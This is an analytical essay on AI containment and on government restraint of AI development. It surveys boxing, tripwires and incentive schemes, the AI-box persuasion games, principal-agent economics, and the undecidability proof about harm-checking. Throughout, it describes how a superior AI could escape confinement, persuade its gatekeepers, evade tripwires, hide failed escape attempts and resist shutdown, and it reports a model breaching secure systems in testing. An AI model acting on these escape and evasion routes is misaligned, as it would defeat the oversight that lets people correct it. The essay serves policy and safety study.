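# Can less capable overseers contain advanced AI, and should governments restrain its development?

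## The two questions and how they are connected

Controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is partly a problem in computer science and partly one in law. The control question is whether people, or weaker AI systems working for them, can keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The restraint question is whether governments should slow, license or stop the development of such systems, or rely on existing law and on the companies that build them. In May 2023, both questions came up in testimony before the US Senate and in an essay written against that testimony.

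The witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy invited him to name two or three reforms. In the record Hendrix published as *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, and outside experts would audit the results. His example of a test was whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's computers, so the control question was part of the licensing proposal from the start. Altman wanted the agency for the approach to artificial general intelligence, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not call for one.

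John O. McGinnis, a professor of constitutional law at Northwestern University, answered in *AI's Future*, a Law & Liberty essay whose opening RealClearBooks (2023) reposted on 2 June. McGinnis saw licensing as a form of the precautionary principle, which requires whoever introduces a possibly dangerous thing to show first that it is safe, and he expected an agency built on that principle to do more harm than good. He thought existing law was the better tool because privacy law could cover AI and the owners of AI systems could be liable for discrimination. He conceded that no existing law deals with an AI system that escapes human control, but replied that such an event is improbable and that "the threat is not imminent".

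So the two men disagreed less than it seemed, since neither thought that the chatbots of 2023 needed a licensing agency. They differed over how seriously to take systems that did not yet exist, and over whether officials could do anything useful about them in advance. Altman's view of the remedy also changed. When senators raised prior government approval of models at a hearing in May 2025, he called it "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025).

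### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. An AGI could keep a shop's accounts, negotiate its lease and learn new stock software the following week. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called AGI "a weakly defined term". The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines it more strictly, as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best people. By that definition, a brilliant system that acts only on request is not AGI. The distinction matters because Aguirre wants governments to block systems that combine all three, while companies go on building powerful tools that lack at least one.

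Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Chess programs already beat every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would outperform human experts by the same margin in law, biology and persuasion.

An overseer is the person, institution or AI system that checks another AI system and can stop it. It is like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, which works well while the instructor is the better driver. The control question is about what happens when the pupil is the much better driver and the instructor can no longer tell a bold manoeuvre from a mistake. That difference in ability is the capability gap.

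Containment means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its overseers approve. A prison contains its inmates in this sense when guards read every letter and listen to every call. Alignment means making a system's goals match what its developers or users intend. A financial adviser who wants commissions rather than growth in the client's savings is misaligned with the client, even when both goals would lead to the same recommendation. Restraint is any government measure that slows, sets conditions on or stops the development of more capable AI. A comparable rule in medicine bars companies from selling a new drug until a regulator approves it.

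Containment means limiting what an AI system can do, while alignment means shaping what it tries to do. A bank similarly relies on both a locked vault and honest cashiers. The lock stops a dishonest cashier unless the cashier knows more about locks than the person who fitted it. An honest cashier won't steal even if someone leaves the vault open, but the bank can only infer honesty from conduct. Both problems are harder for AI developers, because the further a system's abilities exceed its overseers', the more easily it can escape containment and the harder its conduct is to judge.

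Senators asked Altman about both approaches in 2023. Christopher Coons asked about giving models a set of written values, and Altman called that extremely important. Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid dangerous abilities or only dangerous acts, and Altman wanted limits on both.

Aligning an AI system would not guarantee that people could control it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November 2026 that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became intelligent enough, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). People who cannot understand what a system is doing will struggle to correct it when their wishes change or when the alignment proves flawed.

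### The argument for restraint, premise by premise

The case for restraint as a response to loss of control needs six premises.

1. AI systems will surpass the people and institutions that oversee them.
2. No overseer can reliably contain a system much more capable than itself.
3. Some of these systems will have reason to resist correction or shutdown.
4. The resulting harm could be irreversible.
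5. Governments can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
6. Existing law and the companies' own restraint cannot reduce it enough.

These premises imply that governments should restrain the development of such systems. The first four describe a danger, and the last two lead from it to a policy. An older argument, in Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, covers much of the same ground as the first four. It also has six premises, running from the feasibility of powerful AI agents, through the difficulty of aligning them, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and estimated about a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070.

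Small differences in confidence about each premise can greatly change the probability of a long chain like this. If each of six premises has a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 5 percent (0.6 to the sixth power). At 90 percent each, that chance rises to about 53 percent. Two people who both find every step more likely than not can therefore differ about tenfold on the probability of the whole chain.

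It also matters which premise a critic rejects, because the argument loses something different when each one fails. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) shows which premises critics reject. It takes the statements about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026 and uses several language models to break each argument into its premises.

If premise 1 is false, there is no capability gap, and the whole argument from loss of control fails. That leaves only ordinary regulation of what people do with AI. Ten speakers in the podcast collection gave this reply, saying they saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Of all the replies, this one is the most likely to become outdated, and part of the collection is now eight years old.

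If premise 2 fails, the danger is real but manageable. A regulator would then have a good reason to require developers to use the containment that works, and a case for inspections, but the danger would not be a reason to ban the system or halt development.

Rejecting premise 3 means assuming that no system will try to escape, while accepting that people could not contain one that did. McGinnis relies on this reply, arguing that the human will to power came from evolution and that a designed machine need not share it. The podcast collection contains six arguments of the same type. He is right that intelligence does not bring an urge to dominate, but it does not bring goodwill either. The premise also does not require a lust for power, because a system with almost any unfinished task has some reason to avoid being switched off before the task is done. McGinnis also asks how a superintelligence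 could be so ignorant as to destroy humanity by blunder, but it could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

Two of the best-known participants in this debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, disagree about premise 4. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun, an optimist, with Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current technology can do. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to follow, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure allows no second attempt. If LeCun is right, society can learn from AI accidents roughly as it learned from air crashes, and courts can make the responsible company pay. It then no longer follows that governments must act before the harm occurs.

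Someone who gives up premise 5 can accept everything about the danger and still oppose government restraint. Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, supports efforts to build what he calls the brakes. Yet in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he accepts that restraint can concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and that these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of the measures actually on offer, even while a significant risk from misaligned systems remains.

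If premise 6 fails, restraint may still be necessary, but a new law is not. The heads of two leading companies disagreed on this premise on 30 November 2026. OpenAI proposed that developers agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that self-regulation is not enough and asked for a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies the central difference as who decides. McGinnis's position on this premise is weaker than his essay's general preference for existing law suggests. He defends existing law for privacy and discrimination but admits that it has a gap for loss of control, where his case has to rest on premises 3 and 5 and on timing.

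Most of these disputes concern how the world works. Koçak and colleagues traced each clash over existential risk to its root disagreements, the ones from which the others followed. On average, about 40 percent of these were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts and 11 percent about values. Evidence could in principle narrow the disagreements about causes and forecasts. The sample is podcast guests, not a cross-section of experts or voters. Language models sorted the disagreements, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The figures are also weak evidence about premises 5 and 6, where attitudes to government probably matter more.

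### Why one answer does not settle the other

Premises 1 to 4 can all be true while premise 5 is false, so a person may doubt containment and still oppose restraint. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, comes close to this position. He thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that the use of AI in bioweapons research is a real threat. He is also a prominent sceptic of AI regulation, as Robert Wiblin notes when introducing an interview with him. One of his reasons, which would apply to any technology, is that in a democracy the government is supposed to react to an impulse that comes first from the public.

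The reverse combination, that people can control AI but governments should still regulate it, is just as coherent. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the 2023 hearing that AI systems were "within our control today" and in the same testimony asked Congress for rules on high-risk uses. She did not want a new agency, and her rules would have governed uses of AI, not its development. Aguirre goes much further. He thinks superhuman AI is uncontrollable, but he adds that many of the dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment. Whoever owned an obedient superintelligence could gather economic and political power on a scale that no company has had. He also lists mass unemployment and war between states that fear each other's systems, and all three dangers could arise without an AI system escaping.

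In practice, the answers to the two questions influence each other. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, observe that people who would leave AI to the market usually assume, at least tacitly, that it will not become very powerful, since hardly anyone defends a free market in nuclear weapons. They propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on their ability to write good ones later. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, considers the collapse of the old split between "accelerationists" and "doomers" overdue, and positions like Winter and Bullock's, which fit neither camp, are a good reason to agree.

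### The state of AI in December 2026

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, now write much of the code for their successors; Winter and Bullock cite engineers at some leading companies who put the share at a significant majority. An open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed asks for the means to pace this work, and Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* reads it as claiming that the companies are close to automating AI research completely. The models can also break into technology companies' secure systems, and one of Google's models did so during testing in May, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which adds that they are not yet willing or able to do something like shutting down a regional power grid. Governments have started to act on these abilities. In June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic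 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public for a time. LawAI described the result as a de facto licensing regime. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July only after what it called a green light from the government, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported. By September OpenAI had rated its next model, Astra, its first model at the "critical" level of cyber capability, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) described a voluntary government review before release. McGinnis advised in 2023 that regulators should wait until the threat was nearer and they understood it better, but it is nearer now and officials are already deciding which models the public may use.

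## Why a more intelligent system might be impossible to confine

Premise 2 in the argument for restraint, that no overseer can reliably contain a system much more capable than itself, rests mainly on an informal argument that predates any system it could apply to. Suppose a company keeps a superintelligence on an isolated computer and asks it to design drugs. The engineers block every escape route they can foresee, but the system is better at this than they are and may find one they missed. They cannot block all output, because the company wants the designs. Chemists then make the drugs and patients take them, so the system already affects the world through people who cannot fully check its work. The engineers must also succeed every day, because a single escape or disastrous design may do irreversible harm.

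The last step depends partly on how risk accumulates over repeated use. If each use of the system carries an independent probability p of a containment failure, the probability of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the probability of at least one failure in a thousand uses is about 63 percent. But a system that tries to escape may not get many attempts, since its overseers can switch it off if they catch one. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 20 percent chance of being caught, the system escapes before it is stopped only about 5 percent of the time (0.01 divided by 0.21). The argument therefore holds only if the system is far enough ahead of its overseers to hide its failed attempts as well as to succeed eventually. It also depends on the system trying to escape, which is premise 3 and a separate question.

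### From a docile machine to a leakproof world

In 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected machines "to take control" at some stage, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas. The statistician I. J. Good was more optimistic in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he hoped for a single machine "oracle" under United Nations control and guessed that this would happen by 1978. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

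In its best-known sentence, the later paper calls that machine the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out this condition when they quote the sentence, as a Gizmodo article pointed out. The condition is also circular. A machine's advice on how to control it is worth following only if the machine already aims to help, in which case the advice is much less urgent. A machine that merely sounded docile would also give advice, and the people who needed that advice would have difficulty telling it from a docile one.

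In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed building advanced AI inside a simulated world, watching how it behaves there and releasing it only if it seems harmless. A truly leakproof simulation would let nothing out, but running one is pointless unless people can observe it, and observing it lets out information that can change what they do. A system that understood its observers could give them reasons to release it, such as the promise of curing diseases. So Chalmers also required that no information about people leak in. He doubted that even this would contain a far superhuman system, which might learn about its makers from quirks in the design of its world.

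He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because observers might be able to study them usefully before the gap in intelligence grew too wide. Developers have since abandoned his second requirement, which was to keep out information about people. They train frontier models on an enormous quantity of human writing, and nobody had found out how much the restriction would have helped before they gave it up.

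Roman Yampolskiy took the strictest position, arguing in a 2012 paper that an AI should "never be let out of the confinement 'box' regardless of circumstances". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes him as it sets out to turn the informal argument into a theorem. His position avoids the question of when a release would be safe, but leaves the problem of what people do with the output of a confined system.

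### Bostrom's four kinds of capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts the ways of limiting what a system can do into boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. John Danaher, a legal scholar, explains all four in a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Bostrom thought developers would have to put any of these methods in place before a system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be able to stop them.

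Boxing restricts a system's contact with the outside world. Physical boxing removes robot arms and anything else the system could act with, and informational boxing cuts its network connections and limits what it can send. Boxing is simple and works alongside other methods. Builders do not have to imagine every escape route, because they can forbid everything and then permit one channel. But the barriers must be as secure as the builders believe. Bostrom notes that a sealed computer may still emit radio signals, so he would enclose it in metal mesh. Danaher asks how many readers had thought of that before Bostrom mentioned it. The permitted channel is also a weak point, because the system may persuade the person at the other end.

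Incentive methods leave the system some freedom but reward it for cooperating. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the system's goal is to collect tokens, which are secret number sequences that its owners hand over one at a time. The first token is worth 99 percent of everything the system could gain, the second is worth 99 percent of what remains, and so on. The system has less than a 1 percent chance of losing the next token if it cooperates, and at least a 2 percent chance if it rebels. Rebelling therefore reduces what it can expect to gain from the first token by about 1 percent of the total. Securing the later tokens by rebelling would not make up for this, because together they are worth only 1 percent and cooperation would bring most of them anyway.

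The calculation favours cooperation only if the system trusts its owners. They might change their minds, fall ill or fail to recognise good work, and if those risks look larger to the system than the risk of seizing the tokens, it has an incentive to seize them. The owners must also be able to tell whether the system's work serves their interests, which is difficult when the system is far more capable than they are.

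Developers can stunt a system by giving it slow hardware, little memory or restricted data. Bostrom argued that a system stunted too much is just another piece of ordinary software, while one stunted too little may find a way around its handicaps. Restricting data is less reliable than it sounds, because facts about one subject contain clues about others. A database of chemical experiments, for example, also holds information about the instruments, methods and habits of the people who ran them.

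Tripwires are automatic checks that shut a system down if they detect attempts to breach the box, unexpectedly fast improvement in its abilities, or signs in its internal processing that its goals are changing. Bostrom considered them important during development but doubted that they would contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way to defeat any check people could devise. He also saw that even a tripwire that works is useless if impatient developers restart the system after a token repair.

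Two reviewers of the debate thought the difficulty was exaggerated. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wondered why people couldn't just pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Clegg has a good point about a system that runs in one building, but his remedy gets weaker once copies run elsewhere or hospitals depend on the same machines. Both remedies also require overseers who notice the trouble in time and still want to act. Kelly added that AI had not yet made a decision that its creators regretted, but that is no longer very reassuring after the break-in by one of Google's models in May 2026.

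Even successful capability control protects people only from the system inside the box. The reading-group notes compare it to slowing down AI research, because both allow time to find a better solution, but a less careful developer may meanwhile build an uncontained system that overtakes the contained one. Containment therefore raises the question of government restraint, since one company can box its own model, but only a government, or an agreement that the other developers keep, can make everyone do so.

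### Why a perfectly sealed system is useless

An AI system is useful only if someone outside it acts differently because of its output. A useful system therefore has some influence over what happens in the world, and that influence can be harmful. A channel that can carry a good drug design, for example, can carry a harmful one just as easily. A system whose output changed nothing outside could do no harm, but it would also be useless. Perfect containment and usefulness therefore exclude each other by definition, however the system is confined.

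Overseers can still severely restrict what a system can communicate. Yampolskiy suggested letting it answer only yes or no, which Alfonseca and colleagues describe as a possible defence against manipulation. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, but twenty answers can single out one possibility among about a million (2 to the 20th power). The restriction is therefore only as strict as the limit on the number of questions, although it helps that the questioner chooses the topics. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the broader idea of an "oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even there.

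A gain in usefulness need not bring an equal gain in danger. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof can have a simple program check each step, so it hardly matters whether the system that wrote the proof is honest. Much of what people would want from a superintelligence, such as drug designs, legal strategies and economic advice, is harder to check. The share of a system's work that people can verify without trusting it is therefore a better measure of the danger than the number of words it may send.

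### The AI-box games

Sceptics find persuasion the hardest step in the argument to believe. They can't imagine any words that would make them release a dangerous machine. By 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had heard this objection often enough that he devised a role-play to test it. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it, and they exchange text messages for at least two hours. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper must freely choose to let the AI out, so tricking them into typing the words of release does not count. A gatekeeper who keeps the AI confined wins a small sum.

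Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let him out. After people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. Other people took up the game. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is an account by someone who lost. Yudkowsky's rules forbid both players to reveal anything but the result.

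Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and that range assumes the opponents were a random sample, which they were not. The first two gatekeepers had said they could hardly imagine any words that would change their minds, whereas the later three seemed merely curious to Yudkowsky, who admitted that the money tempted him. Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to manipulation, accepted a philosophical point or wanted to make the game more interesting. Every gatekeeper also knew that there was no machine and that a wrong decision could cost money but not cause a catastrophe. Real overseers could consult colleagues or require several signatures, but the rules exclude both.

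The games may also understate the danger, because the AI player was only human and a real overseer might have to resist a superintelligence for years. With errors in both directions and no transcripts, there is no good way to correct the results, which Yudkowsky himself called "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are some evidence against anyone's certainty that no conversation could change their mind, since at least some people who claimed this were wrong, but they are almost no evidence of how often a trained team would fail.

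### Hinton's remark, and the case of states and companies

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued from the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, quotes the remark and calls it arguably incorrect. It is certainly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the clearest cases of a wide gap in intelligence are between people and other animals, and no animal designed humans, chose what they learned or had a switch to turn them off. AI developers have all those advantages. The animal cases do suggest that control by the less intelligent party rarely comes about by itself.

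Bowkis offers states and large companies as a counterexample. They combine the knowledge and skills of many people and can do things no individual could, including terrible things such as starting wars, yet people have steered them, imperfectly, mostly to human benefit. Bowkis also gives the main reply, which is that individuals have managed this only by getting a similarly powerful body to apply rewards and penalties, as when the European Union legislates against social media companies or one state imposes sanctions on another. A customer alone cannot control a multinational company. Bostrom similarly argued that social and legal pressure depends on a balance of power, so it can't restrain an AI that has become stronger than everyone who might punish it.

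States and companies also consist of people. They make decisions only as fast as people can discuss them, their employees can refuse orders or talk to journalists, and none of their staff is much more intelligent than the most intelligent regulator. A superintelligence would have none of these limits. So the example does not show that a weaker overseer can control a stronger system alone, but it does suggest setting one powerful system against another. Bowkis draws this lesson and favours schemes in which rival AI systems expose each other's errors to a human judge.

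That method depends on a balance of power between rival machines, so the most dangerous failure would be for them to join together. Good expected their rivalry to end. He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves into one, and he welcomed this as a possible route to world government.

### What the economics of delegation can show

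The principal-agent problem in economics is a closer parallel. A principal hires an agent who has different interests and knows more about the job. Danaher's example is a house buyer who sends someone to view houses and can't tell how many that person actually visited. An agency rent is what the agent gains from such imperfect monitoring, beyond the pay the job would otherwise require. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that fears of an AI takeover do not fit the large literature on such failures. People routinely hire agents who know more than they do, and the losses are usually bearable.

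Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed that literature and found that it tells us much less than Hanson thought. After a long search and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The great majority of models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A catastrophe that the principal never imagined cannot happen in such a model, so the modest losses these models predict follow partly from their assumptions. The results are also fragile, because a small change in the task or the available information can completely change the best contract.

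They also separated two fears that Hanson treats as one. In the first, the system does something disastrous while carrying out its task, and the loss would indeed appear as an enormous agency rent. In the second, which they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems collect rents of an ordinary size, build up wealth and influence, and later push people aside. The economic models cover how much an agent can extract but not what it does with the proceeds.

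Most of the models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, argues mainly that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that institutions usually stop them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals that developers give an AI system with contracts that cannot cover every circumstance. Between people, courts and custom fill many of the gaps. Carlier and Davidson suggest that if contracts with AI became unenforceable, people would promptly realise it and stop using AI. That is plausible if the AI cheats openly, but less so if it hides its cheating well.

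Hanson replied in a comment on Carlier and Davidson's article that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it explained many real failures. This is a fair defence of the literature as a guide to human affairs. But the house buyer who misses a trick can turn to surveyors, rival agents and judges who could see through it, while an overseer of a superintelligence might have nobody comparable. Competition could help, since AI systems are cheap to copy and rivals hold rents down, but it would help less if the competitors were copies of one model with the same goals.

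The economics refutes the crude version of the argument, which says that a party who knows less can never manage one who knows more. It supports the view that an agent with more information can be controlled within institutions at least as capable as the agent. It doesn't give Hanson or his critics good evidence about whether an agent with greater general ability can be controlled.

### Intelligence, power and tasks with a ceiling

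A system could also be far more intelligent than its overseers without being more powerful. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small growth in brain size that preceded human dominance. Davis replied that Bostrom had ignored the much larger growth before it, which gave no earlier animal similar dominance. Prisons also hold many people who are cleverer than their guards, because the guards have the walls, the keys and greater numbers.

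Davis is right that intelligence alone has no physical effect, but this objection is strongest against a system that nobody consults. Prisons don't ask inmates to redesign the locks or run the payroll. The owners of a superintelligence would want its help with that kind of work, and every task they hand over adds to its power. Davis's point favours containment as long as overseers are willing to give up much of the system's benefit.

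Some tasks also have a ceiling beyond which more intelligence doesn't help. No superintelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because a player who makes no mistakes can always get at least a draw. Weather forecasting has a different kind of ceiling, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small measurement errors grow exponentially, and after about ten days a detailed forecast is worse than the historical average. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days (ten doublings). Parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for similar reasons, which would make it harder to steer a particular person precisely over a long period.

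Such ceilings limit prediction more than they limit action. A good pinball player cannot forecast the ball's path for a whole game, but can keep the ball within reach of the flippers. Swindlers can succeed without predicting how any one victim will respond, because they can try many. A ceiling would keep the system confined only if it closed every route out, because the system needs only one. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no strong reason to expect a general ceiling near the human level, and Good thought it "odds on" that none existed.

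The limits of intelligence can also help the overseer, though. No system, however intelligent, can read a message encrypted with a secret, truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. According to the reading-group notes, Christiano has proposed using cryptography to stop a system from interacting with its surroundings. This could confine the system much more securely than Bostrom's metal mesh, but it would not protect the person who reads its answers.

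## The proof that no program can guarantee containment

Alfonseca and colleagues set out to replace the informal argument for premise 2 with a theorem. They make generous assumptions: people have built a perfect box and defined harm precisely enough for a computer to work with, and experts can study the boxed system for as long as they like before deciding whether to let it act. Even then, no program could always determine correctly whether the system would hurt anyone. The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

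### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten and stops at zero. Others run forever, such as one that starts at one and keeps adding one until it reaches a negative number. It can be much harder to tell whether a program will finish. For example, a short program could test whole numbers one after another for an exception to a mathematical conjecture and stop at the first one. This program finishes only if the conjecture is false, so predicting whether it will finish is as hard as settling the conjecture. Running it may not help, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never.

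The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose someone had written one as a program called Halts. Anyone could then use it to build a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as input. Contrary runs Halts to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the program would finish, and stops if it would not.

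Contrary is then given its own text as input. If Halts predicts that Contrary will finish, Contrary runs forever, and if Halts predicts that it will run forever, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so Halts cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halts to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue is wrong if even one author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the entry says.

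### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a checking program called Harm. It takes any program R and any input D, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world, and must always correctly determine whether running R on D would harm people. A second program, Control, blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no. This is more than containment usually means, because every harmless run must be allowed to act on the world. A sealed computer with no output would fail this test, although it is contained in the ordinary sense.

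To see why Harm cannot exist, take any computation T and any input I, and put them into this short program:

    HaltHarm(T, I):
        run T on I
        harm people

T is pure calculation, cut off from the outside world, so the first step can't hurt anyone. The computer reaches the second step only if T finishes on I, so HaltHarm is harmful if T finishes and harmless if T runs forever. If we had a perfect Harm, we could apply it to HaltHarm to determine whether any T finishes on any I. But no program can solve the halting problem, so a perfect Harm can't exist.

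A less ambitious checker could simulate each program in isolation and raise the alarm if harm occurred. It would eventually catch every harmful program, but it would examine some harmless ones forever. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's co-authors, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that people waiting for the result could not tell whether the checker was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI.

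To apply this general theorem about programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Checking the system would then be as hard as checking every program. Most of the later dispute is about this assumption.

### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's second result uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can decide for every program whether it does. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it ever prints the letter X, or accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which are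 often easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues treat superintelligence as a property of what a program computes, and conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, accepts the result about harm, given how the paper defines it, but rejects this second result. Two programs can give identical answers at very different speeds, and speed seems to matter to intelligence. ChatGPT would have impressed few people if it had taken a year to answer each question. If intelligence depends partly on speed, it does not depend only on inputs and outputs, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

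Fox is right that the proof has a gap, but the gap may not help much, because it is usually also impossible to decide whether an arbitrary program meets a time limit on every possible input. The second result is less worrying because nobody needs to examine every possible input to recognise intelligence. People can set an exam that has a fixed number of questions and a time limit, and that anyone can mark. The exam might miss a system that hides its ability, but the failure would be due to deception rather than a limit on what can be computed.

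### What the theorem does and does not prove

The theorem proves that no checker always finishes and is right about every program and every input. Every checker therefore fails on some program, though not necessarily the same one. Any particular program, run on a particular input, is either harmful or harmless, so a checker that gives the same answer every time, either "harmful" or "harmless", would be right about it, though useless in general. The difficulty is knowing which answer is right, and people can often work that out. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks that advanced AI is uncontrollable, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the paper proves its result "only for arbitrary programs".

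*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, also argues that a limit on what can be proved in general does not rule out proofs in particular cases. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, Turing's proof about programs in general does not prevent us from predicting what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

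The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. HaltHarm is two lines long, and it would defeat a checker of any intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an ordinary smartphone app won't lead to nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence. They may be right, but their doubt comes from the informal argument, not the theorem. The theorem would still hold if the overseer were far more intelligent than the system, so it can't show that containment fails because of a capability gap.

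The paper uses busy beavers to illustrate how hard such problems are, but they have since become a good example of how particular cases can be solved without a general method. A busy beaver is the program of a given size, on a very simple type of computer, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the case of five internal states was still unsettled, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of the candidate programs. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it with a computer-checked proof. The work took years even though the programs fit on one line, which gives the pessimists some support.

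*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses the halting problem to argue for a much larger conclusion, that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. It proposes that diverse, partly misaligned AI agents should keep each other in check. The researchers tested language models in ten ethical debates and found that open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. The theorem does not favour the proposal for agents to check each other, whatever its other merits, because a group of interacting programs is also a program and is no easier to predict.

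### The price of each way around it

A checker can avoid all dangerous mistakes by blocking every program that it can't prove harmless. The theorem permits this because it rules out only a checker that never passes a dangerous program and never blocks a harmless one. A checker that never passes a dangerous program must therefore block some harmless ones. At the extreme, it blocks everything, and Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rightly says that a verifier is useless if it never certifies anything. No theorem can determine how much useful work a cautious checker would block, because that depends on the programs and the skill of the people who write the checker.

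Alfonseca and colleagues would accept a small rate of error instead of a guarantee, which they think is the best anyone can hope for. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether weaker overseers can keep that rate low. A low average error rate is also less reassuring when the system being checked can choose what to submit, because it may look for the rare cases that the checker gets wrong.

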